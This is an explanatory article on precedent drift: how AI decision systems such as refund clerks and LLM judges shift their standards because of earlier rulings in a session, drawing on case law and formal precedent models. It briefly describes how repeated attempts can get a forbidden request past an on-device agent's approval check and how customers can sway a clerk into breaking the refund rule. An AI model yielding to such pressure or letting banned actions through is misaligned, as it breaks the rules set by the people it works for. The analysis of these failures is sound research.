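# Precedent drift and the consistency of AI rulings over long interactions

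## What are rulings, precedents and precedent drift in an AI system?

Precedent drift occurs when the standard a decision-maker applies changes because of its own earlier rulings or its dealings with the people involved, rather than because the rule changed. The AI systems discussed here run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Companies use them to decide refunds, remove posts, grade answers and approve actions. One system may decide dozens of cases in a row with its earlier answers still in its input.

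Suppose an online shop has an AI clerk handle late returns. The shop refunds anything returned within 30 days of delivery. After that, the clerk may grant a refund only if illness or a comparable emergency kept the customer from returning the item in time. One customer writes on day 34 with a hospital discharge letter covering the previous two weeks, and the clerk grants an exception. A later customer writes on day 41 and asks for the same exception because of a work trip. The second claim should fail under the rule, but the clerk may refuse it less readily than it would have if the first customer had never written.

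A ruling is a decision the clerk makes on one case under a stated or implied rule. A session is one continuous interaction in which the model can read its earlier rulings; here it is the whole queue. A precedent is an earlier ruling that bears on how a later, similar case comes out. The first ruling is a precedent for the second because both customers are late and both offer an excuse. A lawyer would tell the clerk to "distinguish" the hospital case, meaning decline to follow it because the work trip differs in a way that matters.

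Refund clerks of this kind exist. AWS's announcement *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) lists refunds among the things an agent can process with no human involved. Wheatley's *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (2026) describes an agent that verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived and issues the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the refund is above a pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgment. That agent stays with one customer and keeps the context throughout. If every customer gets a separate conversation, the only precedents in each one are rulings on that same customer. In a back-office queue like the shop's, one customer's exception is still in the text when the agent rules on the next customer.

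### How a language model meets its earlier rulings

A language model works from its context, which is the text it reads before it writes its next output, including its own earlier answers. It has no separate record of past decisions to look up, as a judge does, unless somebody builds one. In the refund queue, the context holds the shop's rule, the first customer's message and letter, the clerk's reply granting the refund, whatever came in between, and the second customer's message. The model uses all of this to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

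*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses a verdict as the output of the model's probability function applied to x ⊕ C, where x is the case and C is the context joined to it, which may include the dialogue history. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for a session. At each step, the agent receives the new request together with every earlier request and every action it took. It then draws its next action (carry out the request, skip it, or ask the user) from a probability distribution that depends on all of them.

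So the hospital exception and the shop's rule both enter the second case as input text. How much weight the model gives each depends on its training and on the wording. No mechanism makes the earlier ruling binding or keeps it from influencing the new one. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains how this applies to the common practice of grading many items in one prompt. When the model writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, it has already read the other 24 items and its own first eleven verdicts, and nothing in its design forces the twelfth verdict to be independent of them.

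The natural comparison is a fresh context, with the rule and the present case but no earlier cases or rulings. If the shop gives the clerk the work-trip claim in a fresh context, the hospital exception cannot affect the answer.

### Why the same case can get two answers

Even in a fresh context, the clerk may refuse the work trip today and refund it tomorrow. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the model chooses each token at random from the candidates, giving more probable ones more weight, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If the clerk has a 90% chance of refusing and a 10% chance of granting, an average of one run in ten will end in a refund, even though the clerk's standard has not changed. Each token also constrains the ones after it, so a reply that happens to open with "Unfortunately" is likely to end in a refusal. *The Outputs of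 Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls such output path-dependent and points out that the same question can therefore get inconsistent answers on different occasions.

Variation between rulings on the same case in the same context is sampling noise. Setting the temperature to zero should remove it, since the model then always picks the most likely token, but in practice some remains. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result of the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which depends on what else the processor is running. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. After the lab changed the software so that the number of requests processed together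 no longer affected the results, all 1,000 completions were identical. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes the lab's diagnosis that the main cause is fluctuating load on the server. It is reasonable to count the remaining variation as sampling noise too, since it has nothing to do with earlier rulings.

Rulings vary most in close cases. Fu and colleagues found that the probabilities vary noticeably when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and much less when they are near 0 or 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 to pick the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the most common verdict. This varied widely by question. On roughly three questions in ten a judge never changed its verdict, while on one question the most common verdict came up in only 44% of the runs.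 Yagubyan shuffled which answer came first, so the 13.6% reflects sensitivity to order as well as chance. The answers were also deliberately chosen to be closely matched, so a refund desk with mostly clear cases would probably see less variation.

Some authors call this plain variation "drift". *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), for example, measured how often identical prompts gave different texts. This variation differs from precedent drift, but it can also produce conflicting rulings, so two conflicting rulings alone are weak evidence that one influenced the other.

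### Four properties that go by the name of consistency

A shop manager who asks for a consistent AI clerk could want it to give the same answer whenever it sees the same case, treat similar cases alike, follow the written rule, or decide correctly.

Repetition is the easiest to test because the tester does not need to know the right answer. For the same reason, the manager learns little from it. A clerk that refuses every late return, even with a hospital letter, repeats itself perfectly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run an agent several times on each task, take the share p of runs that succeed, and score the task as (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This is deliberate, since they measure accuracy and compliance with constraints separately.

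Rerunning one case cannot test whether like cases are treated alike, because that requires comparing two different cases. The clerk could grant the hospital exception to customers who write fluent English, refuse it to those who don't, and still make the same rulings on a second run. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found something similar among 21 models that they used to judge other models' answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, but the order of the answers swayed them. When each pair was shown in both orders, the first-placed answer's win rate was more than ten percentage points away from 50%.

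A clerk can also treat like cases alike and break the rule every time, by refunding the work trip and then every later work trip. The first mistaken refund sets a precedent, so the clerk can't both treat the next such customer equally and follow the rule. Where the rule is vague, rulings can be inconsistent even though each one fits the rule. The clerk might count a burst pipe as a "comparable emergency" on Monday but not on Tuesday, and each ruling, read alone, would be a fair application of the words.

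A ruling can follow the rule and still be wrong. If the discharge letter is forged, the clerk who faithfully applies the rule to the record still pays out money that was not owed. The rule may also be badly drawn, or the decision-maker may be consistently too harsh or too lenient, which repeating the decision will not reveal. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, illustrates this last problem. Random sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between a judge's repeated scores, so lowering the temperature made the judges look far more reliable, but their severity changed by no more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000. Averaging many runs of such a judge reduces the random variation without correcting the severity. The best judge's error was smaller than the disagreement between two trained human raters on only one of four essay sets.

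The four properties are partly dependent. If every case has one right answer, a clerk that is always right will also repeat itself and treat like cases alike. But a clerk can do both and still be wrong, which is why Norman and colleagues call agreement with oneself necessary but insufficient. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first checks whether a judge's ratings are stable, without using human scores, and compares the judge with people only if it passes. Other tests deliberately combine the properties. *τ-bench* (2024), a test for simulated customer-service agents, reports the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task while following the company's policy. A clerk that handles a case properly 90% of the time has a 43% chance of doing so eight times in a row.

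### Precedent drift and its possible causes

Suppose the shop in the work trip example runs the queue many times and changes only the first case. In these invented results, the clerk refunds the work trip in 5% of runs when the first customer made an ordinary return within 30 days, and in 30% when the first customer had the hospital letter. The rule and the second customer's claim are the same throughout. The clerk would make the mistake in 5% of runs anyway, but the other 25 percentage points are precedent drift, because they come from the precedent.

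Drift is defined by where a change comes from, so it can be for the better or the worse. A clerk that began by refusing genuine hospital cases might drift towards the right standard after one good exception. A precedent can also make a clerk stricter, or keep its standard steady, as when the clerk settles on one reading of "comparable emergency" and keeps to it. If the shop extends the limit to 45 days, the resulting change in the clerk's rulings is not drift.

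Several things could produce the effect. The model may copy its own past answers, so writing "refund granted" for one late customer makes it more likely to write the same for the next. It may compare cases with each other instead of with the rule, so that a work trip seems like a weak excuse compared with a hospital stay but a reasonable one compared with forgetting. A party may apply pressure by arguing, pointing to the earlier exception, or getting a small concession first. Or the model may apply the rule less reliably as text accumulates; Tian and colleagues mention in passing that models use longer prompts less reliably.

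These causes can act together in one session, but they need different remedies. Clearing old cases and rulings out of the context would deal with copying and comparison but would do little about a customer who keeps arguing.

### Which systems, and why it matters to the people ruled on

Many AI systems make rulings like the refund clerk's. Moderation systems decide whether a comment is harmful, and grading systems decide whether a student's answer is correct. Operators of both often put many items in one prompt to save money, so the system sees each item alongside others. Some agents approve actions. Tian and colleagues study small models on a user's own device that decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud, such as deleting a file, and that may be the last check before something irreversible happens. AI judges score the output of other models, and developers use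 the scores to rank systems and to train new ones. These scores don't settle a waiting customer's request, but a judge whose standard shifts during a session can still rank the wrong system first.

The usual argument against inconsistent approvals and denials is that they erode the trust of the people who receive them. Rabanser and colleagues assert this but do not measure it. A more basic complaint is that something unrelated to a claim can decide it. If the second customer's refund depended on who was ahead in the queue, the customer could not contest that, because they cannot see the queue and the clerk probably would not mention it when giving reasons.

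Sampling noise is also unfair because it rewards people who ask again. Tian and colleagues calculate that if a forbidden request has a 5% chance of getting through each time, it is more likely than not to get through at least once in fourteen independent attempts. A customer who accepts the first refusal does worse than one with the same claim who keeps opening new chats.

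## Why do courts stand by earlier rulings, and when do they depart from them?

Stare decisis, Latin for standing by things decided, is the principle that courts follow earlier rulings on the same point of law. It makes a difference only when a judge doubts the earlier ruling, because a judge who agreed with it would reach the same result anyway. Fallon (2001), a constitutional lawyer, therefore wrote that the doctrine's force lies in its tendency to preserve decisions that were wrong, or at least arguably wrong.

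The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that people who come to doubt their own earlier decisions usually just think them through again. A court's past ruling can still be useful as evidence, which the encyclopedia calls theoretical authority. If able judges heard both sides and had time to think, their answer is probably right, so a later judge can rely on it. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, rulings also have practical authority, meaning that they are part of the law and later judges must apply them even if they find them unpersuasive.

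An AI clerk's earlier rulings carry little weight unless somebody decides that they should. They are not part of the shop's rule, and they are weak evidence of the right answer because the same model produced them from the same rule, usually with no more time or information than it has now.

Stare decisis is vertical when a lower court follows a higher one and horizontal when a court follows its own earlier rulings. The vertical duty is strict, so a federal trial judge in the United States cannot overrule the regional court of appeals, no matter how mistaken its ruling looks. The horizontal duty is looser, and most appeal courts can overrule themselves in some circumstances. They generally want a stronger reason than simple disagreement, such as the earlier ruling being plainly wrong. The House of Lords, Britain's highest court until 2009, recognised its power to overrule itself only in 1966.

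### When the same point comes up twice in one case

A separate doctrine, law of the case, applies when a point comes up again in the same proceeding. In *Arizona v. California* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court said that under this doctrine, a court's decision on a rule of law should continue to govern the same issue at later stages of the case. The Tenth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, applied it to a defendant who wanted evidence excluded because, she argued, officers had coerced her into letting them into her hotel room. On her first appeal, the court held that there was no coercion and upheld the refusal to exclude the evidence. When she argued the point again on a second appeal, the court held that law of the case governed.

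This doctrine guides a court's discretion without limiting its power. Courts commonly reopen a point if the evidence is substantially different, if a higher authority has since ruled the other way, or if the earlier decision was clearly wrong and would cause a serious injustice.

Law of the case is the closest legal match to a session in which the refund clerk deals with only one customer. A customer who is refused and simply asks again should get the same answer, but the clerk should reconsider if the customer returns with new evidence, such as a discharge letter. The doctrine fits less well when the clerk deals with several customers. The hospital patient and the business traveller have separate cases, so the clerk ruling on the second is more like a court deciding whether to follow its own precedent.

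*Arizona v. California* also shows that a court's refusal to reopen a point can hurt people who were not parties to the original case. The federal government had represented five Native American tribes in a long dispute over the Colorado River, and a 1964 decree fixed their water rights by the amount of land they could irrigate. The tribes later argued that the government had left some irrigable land out of its claim. The Court refused to recalculate. It thought law of the case was too loose a standard for such a decree, because states and water projects had planned around the 1964 figures. It also held that the government's representation bound the tribes.

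### What part of a ruling binds

The binding part of a judgment is its ratio decidendi, the proposition of law on which the court decided the case. Anything else the judges say about the law is obiter dicta, remarks in passing, which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow. Judgments rarely label their own ratio, and even when judges try to put it into one sentence, that wording does not bind later courts.

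In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her although she had no contract with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the product was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use and a thing that could injure someone if carelessly made. Each description is true, but each would make the ruling cover a different range of products. Lawyers choose among them by reading the court's reasoning as a whole, though sometimes the reasoning doesn't settle the choice.

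The refund clerk's hospital ruling has the same problem. It could stand for refunding customers who were in hospital, who were ill, who could not get to a post office, or who had a sympathetic reason and a document to prove it. On either of the last two readings, the customer who was on a work trip has a decent claim. If the clerk replied "we're happy to make an exception in your circumstances", there is hardly any reasoning to show which reading is right.

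Courts can also revise their view of what an old case decided. Peters, in *Foolish Consistency* (1996), describes how the Supreme Court did this with *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 abortion ruling. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), a majority reaffirmed what it called Roe's essential holding, which included a right to choose abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb. Roe had also set different rules for each trimester of pregnancy. The three justices who wrote the main opinion did not count this framework as part of the essential holding, and the Court dropped it.

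### Distinguishing a precedent

When a precedent covers a new case, the later court must either follow it or distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts. Even a lower court can distinguish a higher court's ruling that it cannot overrule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an invented example about trusts. A trustee wrongly gives away property that belongs to someone else. The recipient paid nothing but acted in good faith, and the court orders the property returned. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The court may let this recipient keep it because they relied on the gift and would now be worse off without it.

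A court that distinguishes a precedent faces two formal limits. The new ruling must keep all the factors in the old ratio and add to them, which makes it narrower. It must also be compatible with the old result, as it is here because the first recipient had not relied on the gift. A court therefore cannot distinguish a precedent by citing something that was equally true in the earlier case. That would amount to holding that the earlier court weighed the facts wrongly, which is a reason for overruling.

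Philosophers disagree about what a precedent must be for this practice to make sense. If a precedent lays down a rule, lower courts' power to keep adding exceptions to it is odd. If its force comes from the principles behind it, it is hard to explain why the ratio should matter so much. A third account treats a precedent as a decision about the balance of reasons in one set of facts. Later courts must accept that decision as correct for those facts, and they distinguish it by showing that new facts change the balance. Some formal models of precedent build on a similar idea.

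### A real line of rulings, from distinguishing to overruling

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the federal ban on indecent language on the air, narrowed, distinguished and finally disavowed its own precedents over a line of rulings. The FCC is an agency, but like a court it rules on complaints one at a time and cites its earlier rulings. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts this history in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009).

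In 1975 the Commission ruled that a daytime broadcast of the comedian George Carlin's "Filthy Words" monologue was indecent, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1978. The Commission at first read this precedent narrowly, stressing that Carlin had used the words repeatedly. In 1987 it dropped the view that it could act only against deliberate repetition of the monologue's seven words. It still distinguished literal descriptions of sex or excretion, which could be indecent depending on the context, from swear words used only as expletives, which had to be deliberate and repeated to be indecent.

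Then, at the Golden Globe Awards, the singer Bono used a swear word once, for emphasis. The Commission's staff applied the existing distinction and found nothing indecent, but the full Commission reversed them in 2004. It acknowledged that earlier rulings conflicted with its decision and declared them no longer good law, in effect overruling them. The Commission did not penalize NBC, because the old precedents would have allowed the broadcast and NBC had no notice of the change.

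The Commission next took up two Fox broadcasts from 2002 and 2003, before the change. It argued that the old protection for isolated swear words rested only on staff rulings and passing remarks. It also distinguished the earlier rulings on the grounds that one broadcast was planned, used more than one offensive word and literally described excrement, while in the other the singer Cher had used a swear word with its sexual meaning to insult her critics. Finally, it argued that the 2004 ruling had removed any doubt. The Supreme Court remarked that the explanation about Cher "may not be entirely convincing", but held that this didn't matter because the Commission plainly knew that it was changing its position.

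### How much explanation a change needs

The lower court in the Fox case required an agency that changed course to explain why its original reasons no longer held and why the new rule served the law at least as well as the old one. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this requirement, with four justices dissenting. An agency must show that it knows it is changing position, and it may not depart from a policy silently or ignore rules still on the books. It also needs good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to prove that they are better than the reasons for the old one.

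An agency sometimes owes a fuller explanation, such as when its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. The Court required this because the agency has to address those facts and that reliance, not because change is suspect in itself.

This standard is modest, but it is useful for AI rulings because it distinguishes deliberate change from drift. A clerk that has refused refunds for burst pipes can start granting them if it acknowledges the earlier refusals and gives a reason for the new reading. If it starts granting them without noticing the change, it fails the standard, even if the new reading is better. However, a language model can easily write a sentence that acknowledges a change and gives a reason for it, and the stated reason may not be what caused the change.

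Courts usually apply a stricter test before they overrule a precedent. According to Peters, the justices in *Casey* considered whether the old rule had proved unworkable, whether people had relied on it so much that ending it would cause special hardship, whether later law had made it outdated, and whether the facts had changed or now looked different. Applying that test, they kept Roe's central holding, even though some of them had reservations about it. Thirty years later the Court overruled Roe in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). The majority called adherence to precedent a norm but not an inexorable command, while the dissenters accused it of abandoning stare decisis. Judges can evidently disagree about the same precedent even when they have a list of factors to consider.

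### Giving weight to a series and not to a single ruling

Many countries with civil-law systems, which rest on comprehensive written codes, don't treat a single ruling as binding. French law on civil wrongs is based on five short articles of the Civil Code, and a French judgment must cite the code rather than an earlier case. Lawyers still argue from the many cases that interpret those articles. Under the doctrine of jurisprudence constante, or settled case law, something like stare decisis can emerge, but only after a long series of similar decisions.

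This would be a sensible safeguard for the refund clerk in one respect, because a single mistaken exception would carry no weight. But a series of rulings is persuasive largely because different judges, looking at different cases, kept reaching the same answer. If the clerk refunds the second work trip because it refunded the first, and the third because it refunded the first two, then ten refunds are no better evidence than one. The shop could rely on a series of AI rulings only if it knew that the clerk had made each one in a fresh context, without seeing the others.

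### Is there any reason to follow a ruling that was wrong?

The oldest argument for precedent is that people in the same position should be treated equally, so if one person got a certain result, the next should get it too. Peters argues against this with an example about the bar exam. Candidate X fails, but a clerical error turns the result into a pass, and X becomes a lawyer. Candidate Y gets the same score and is refused. If equality in itself gave Y a claim to be admitted, the mistake about X would be a reason to admit another unqualified lawyer. Peters thinks it is no reason at all, because X and Y were both entitled to the correct treatment and only Y got it.

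Many people will still feel that Y has a grievance. Peters suggests that they may be worried about consequences, such as the public losing confidence in the exam, or that their complaint may really be about X, since comparing the two cases reveals X's undeserved pass. Neither concern gives Y a right to benefit from the same error.

Peters seems right about clear mistakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that equality does not require repeating them. But it makes an exception for cases where the law allows more than one acceptable answer. When a person innocently buys stolen goods, for example, either the buyer or the original owner has to lose out, and legal systems differ over which. Once a court has picked an acceptable answer, equal treatment is a good reason to stay with it. In the shop, a refund for one work trip gives the next business traveller no claim, because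 the rule excludes work trips. A refund for one burst pipe does help the next customer with a burst pipe, because the shop could fairly decide either that a burst pipe is a "comparable emergency" or that it isn't.

Reliance is a different reason for courts to stand by a mistake, since people sign contracts and plan their affairs around past rulings. But an expectation deserves protection only if it was reasonable, and it was reasonable to expect a court to repeat itself only if courts already did so or had an independent reason to. A company that buys stationery from a supplier in January, for example, hasn't promised to buy there again in June. So reliance cannot justify starting a practice of precedent, although it is a strong reason not to drop one suddenly.

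Predictability is a reason to follow precedent that avoids this circularity. Judges make mistakes and disagree, so if each one started afresh, nobody could tell in advance how a case would come out. Following precedent makes rulings easier to forecast, including some wrong ones, so people can stay within the law. But this supports only a limited doctrine, because the harm a precedent does can outweigh the gain in predictability.

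The arguments from economy and restraint concern the courts themselves. The justices in *Casey* wrote that no judicial system could do its work if it looked at every issue afresh in every case. Precedent also limits how far judges can follow their own preferences. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* goes further, arguing that the maxim about treating like cases alike misdescribes what precedent is for. Truly identical questions are rare, and precedent matters because it makes decision-makers ignore even some relevant differences for the sake of stability and coherence. On this view, some injustice in individual cases is a necessary tradeoff rather than a fault in the system.

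But following precedent can also multiply errors, since one wrong decision can lead to a whole line of them. Peters retells a poem by Sam Walter Foss in which a calf wanders home through the woods and leaves a crooked trail. A dog follows it, then a sheep, and the trail eventually becomes a city street, where people complain about the bends for centuries but still follow them. Kozel (2012), in *The Rule of Law and the Perils of Precedent*, argues that following precedent both benefits and harms the rule of law, so the net effect is what matters, and that some departures serve the rule of law better than reaffirming the precedent would.

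Peters objects to treating consistency as valuable in itself, but does not conclude that courts should ignore precedent. Commercial lawyers draft deals on the assumption that the law will stay the same, so frequent reversals in commercial law would cause chaos. When defenders of precedent base their case on reliance, predictability and economy, their disagreement with Peters is mostly about how much those things matter in a particular case.

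### Which of these reasons apply to a model

The benefits that justify precedent in court are often missing from an AI session. A customer who never heard of the hospital exception cannot have relied on it. Following the exception also doesn't make the clerk more predictable to customers, who cannot see the other cases in the queue, although the shop may want rulings it can forecast. Precedent also saves a model little work. A judge who follows it avoids hearing the whole argument again, but a model reads the rule and the new claim in any case, and the old cases add to the text it must process.

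Reliance does apply within one customer's case. If the clerk approves a return and the customer pays for postage, withdrawing the approval harms the customer, much as reopening a settled point in court harms a party who relied on it. Equal treatment applies when the clerk interprets vague terms such as "comparable emergency". Restraint could also be useful, since a clerk that keeps to its settled readings is harder for each new customer to sway. But the same habit would preserve any reading that an earlier customer had already persuaded the clerk to adopt.

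Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judging and AI alignment, the work of getting models to follow human values, share a problem. In both, people write general language in advance for a powerful decision-maker, who then meets situations nobody foresaw. Caputo compares precedent with a model's training data. Judges extend patterns from past cases, models extend patterns from their training text, and both need further guidance when several extensions fit equally well. One proposal is to combine the written principles that developers use to train models with cases showing how the principles apply, after members of the public have deliberated about them.

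In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) explains why cases might help, using the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars. It is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or an ambulance on call, and adding definitions only produces new words to argue about. Each decided case settles one more question, until most new cases resemble one already decided. Rulings on burst pipes and cancelled flights could make the refund rule more specific in the same way.

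This is a good argument for giving a model carefully chosen cases, but a much weaker one for letting it treat its earlier decisions in the session as law. Caputo's training data and deliberated examples come from a process that people can inspect and revise before the model rules on anyone, whereas the hospital exception enters the context only because that customer wrote first. The 2024 paper acknowledges that developers would still have to settle questions of hierarchy and decide how much weight to give each precedent.

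Courts have institutions that settle such questions, but an AI clerk has them only if somebody builds them. Without a hierarchy, a considered decision by the shop's manager and a hasty exception by the clerk can sit in the same context with nothing to show which one prevails. Litigants can ask a higher court to correct a mistake before it affects later cases, but where there is no appeal process, a wrong ruling stays in the context and may influence the next one.

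A published judgment separates the court's reasons from the parties' arguments, and anyone can read it and challenge how a later court uses it. A session produces no such document. The customer's pleading, the clerk's pleasantries and the ruling are all earlier text, and any of them could affect the next answer. The next customer never sees the hospital ruling, so they cannot argue that it was different.

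Finally, the shop may run hundreds of copies of the clerk at once, which weakens one of Peters's arguments. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that the law should speak with one voice. Peters replies that separate courts are not a single agent treating people differently for no reason, since the first court does not know that the second plaintiff exists. Copies of one model working for one shop look much more like a single agent, and a customer whose refund depends on which copy answered has a fair complaint against the shop. Peters's other reply still holds, because granting a second wrong refund doesn't correct the first. But where the rule is vague, two copies can interpret "comparable emergency" in opposite ways at the same time, and neither will have the other's ruling in its context to follow or distinguish.

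## How can a series of defensible rulings move the line?

A clerk's rulings can drift without ever contradicting one another. To see how, we need an exact definition of how an earlier ruling constrains a later one. Researchers in AI and law, a field that builds formal models of legal reasoning, have developed several. They describe a case as a set of factors, which are facts that count for one side or the other. The philosopher Horty (2025) built the best-known theory on this idea, to explain how precedents can bind later courts while leaving them free to handle new situations.

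### When a precedent settles the next case

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sets out two versions of Horty's theory. In the result model, a ruling establishes only that all the factors for the winning side together outweighed all the factors against it. A later case must come out the same way if it is at least as strong for that side, meaning that it has every favourable factor the precedent had and no unfavourable factor the precedent lacked. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning. Formally, if the precedent had factors P for its outcome and C against it, and the new case has P′ and C′, the outcome must be the same if P ⊆ P′ and C′ ⊆ C.

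Suppose a customer returns a coat late because of a burst pipe, but warned the shop before the deadline. Both facts favour a refund. The coat is now out of season and will be hard to resell, which counts against a refund. The clerk grants it anyway. Under the result model, the clerk must then give a refund to the next customer if they also had a burst pipe and gave a warning, and their coat is still in season. If the next customer had a burst pipe and an out-of-season coat but gave no warning, the clerk may decide either way, because one of the favourable factors is missing.

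A set of rulings is inconsistent when it requires both outcomes in a single case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example about stolen trade secrets. Two plaintiffs had taken security measures, and both had products that were easy to reverse-engineer. The first won despite having told outsiders the secret. The second had told nobody and had lost the secret through the defendant's deception, but lost the case despite having the stronger claim.

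Now a case arrives with all four factors: security measures, deception, disclosure and an easily copied product. The deception makes it stronger for the plaintiff than the case the plaintiff won, and the disclosure makes it stronger for the defendant than the case the defendant won. The two precedents therefore require opposite rulings.

### What a stated reason adds

In the reason model, the court also states which factors justified its decision, and those factors alone outweigh everything on the other side. Suppose the clerk wrote that the burst pipe justified a refund even though the coat was out of season. This ranks the pipe above the season whether or not the customer gave a warning, so the customer who gave no warning must now get a refund too. If the clerk had cited both the pipe and the warning, the clerk could still decide that customer's claim either way.

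The reason for a refusal can also determine whether it is consistent with earlier rulings. Suppose a customer with a burst pipe and an out-of-season coat asks for a refund, having already had an exception last month. The clerk can distinguish the precedent and refuse because of last month's exception, a factor absent from the earlier case. But if the clerk refuses because the coat is out of season, it ranks the season above the pipe and contradicts its earlier ruling, even though the customer gets no refund either way.

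*Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* argues that courts develop the common law by building a shared ranking of reasons case by case, rather than by making and amending rules. A ranking built this way has gaps, and within a gap a court can rule either way without contradicting the ranking.

### Two queues without a contradiction

Suppose another shop has no emergency rule and tells its clerk to accept returns that are "slightly late". In two precedents, the clerk granted a refund 3 days after the deadline and refused one 30 days after it. Lateness is a matter of degree, but a fortiori reasoning still works because a shorter delay makes a stronger claim. The clerk must grant anything up to 3 days late, must refuse anything 30 or more days late, and can rule either way on anything from 4 to 29 days late.

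The clerk compares each request with the one before and gives the same answer if the two are within a week of each other. For the first request, it follows whichever precedent is within a week. The requests get later and later in one session, and earlier and earlier in another.

| Step | Rising queue | Days still open | Falling queue | Days still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4–29 | | 4–29 |
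| 1 | 5 days: granted | 6–29 | 25 days: refused | 4–24 |
| 2 | 8 days: granted | 9–29 | 20 days: refused | 4–19 |
| 3 | 12 days: granted | 13–29 | 15 days: refused | 4–14 |
| 4 | 17 days: granted | 18–29 | 10 days: refused | 4–9 |
| 5 | 23 days: granted | 24–29 | 6 days: refused | 4–5 |

Each request is within six days of the one the clerk compared it with, so each ruling looks reasonable next to the last. The rulings within each queue are also consistent. In the rising queue, every refund went to someone less late than the customer refused at 30 days. In the falling queue, everyone refused was later than the customer who got a refund at 3 days. Yet the customer who was 12 days late got a refund in the rising queue and would have to be refused at the end of the falling queue, where the clerk has already refused someone only 10 days late.

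Precedent required none of these ten rulings. A request 5 days late is weaker than one 3 days late, so the earlier refund did not oblige the clerk to grant it. It is stronger than one 30 days late, so the earlier refusal did not oblige the clerk to refuse it. The same holds at every step. The line moved because the clerk kept treating closeness to an earlier case as a reason to follow it, which it is not under the result model. But each free choice became binding once made. After granting a refund at 23 days, the clerk must grant one to everybody who is less late.

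Real judges also follow precedents that do not strictly bind them. *Precedent as Permission* suggests they do this because precedent can be a shortcut and can protect them from pressure, since a judge can claim to be following it regardless of who is right.

The clerk's justification also matters. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that slippery slopes in law usually involve justifications as well as actions. If the clerk grants a refund because the request came "only a few days later than the last one we accepted," the same reason would justify granting the next one. The justification "within a week of the deadline" would have allowed only the first refund in the rising queue.

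### Why the order matters

The two queues contained different requests, but order alone can change the answers. If the rising queue is reversed, the same customers arrive at 23, 17, 12, 8 and 5 days. The clerk refuses the 23-day request because it is within a week of the old refusal at 30. It then refuses the other four because each is within a week of the one before, so all five answers differ from those in the original order.

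Order can matter even when nobody has this habit. Suppose one clerk thinks refunds are acceptable at 25 days, a colleague thinks the limit should be 5, and each must follow the other's precedents. The lenient clerk gets a request at 10 days and the strict one gets a request at 8. If the lenient clerk rules first, both customers get refunds, because the strict clerk can't refuse 8 days after a colleague has accepted 10. If the strict clerk rules first and refuses at 8 days, the lenient clerk has to refuse at 10, so neither customer gets a refund.

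Legal scholars call this path dependence. *The Path Dependence of the Law* finds a strong version of it in complaints about tradition by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. On that reading, legal doctrines reflect accidents that were unrelated to present needs but determined everything that followed.

*The Binding Force of Law* (Sigstad and Spamann) models this idea mathematically. It treats the law as the set of rules that agree with every past ruling. Each new ruling removes the rules that would have decided the case the other way, and judges pick the outcome they prefer whenever some remaining rule supports it. In the late-return example, the possible rules are cut-offs in whole days, and the two precedents leave 27 of them, from 3 days to 29. The rising queue leaves seven, from 23 to 29, and the falling queue leaves three, from 3 to 5, so no cut-off is consistent with both queues.

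They get a similar split with just two cases and two judges who lean in opposite directions. When each judge decides the other's case instead, the surviving rules have almost nothing in common. The law tends to drift toward the leaning of the more common kind of judge, at least when the starting point is balanced. They also show that the number of rulings needed to settle the law grows with the number of relevant features. A clerk who has to weigh illness, price and season as well as lateness would therefore have more room to drift than this one.

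Sigstad and Spamann overstate their result when they write that a series of lawful rulings can turn an implausible outcome into the only plausible one. In their model, the set of surviving rules can only shrink unless a judge overrules something, so an outcome that no surviving rule supports can never regain support. A consistent series of refunds therefore can never reach day 30. But a series can settle everything between the original precedents, and because these are 27 days apart here, that covers nearly the whole question.

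### The contradiction may be the correct ruling

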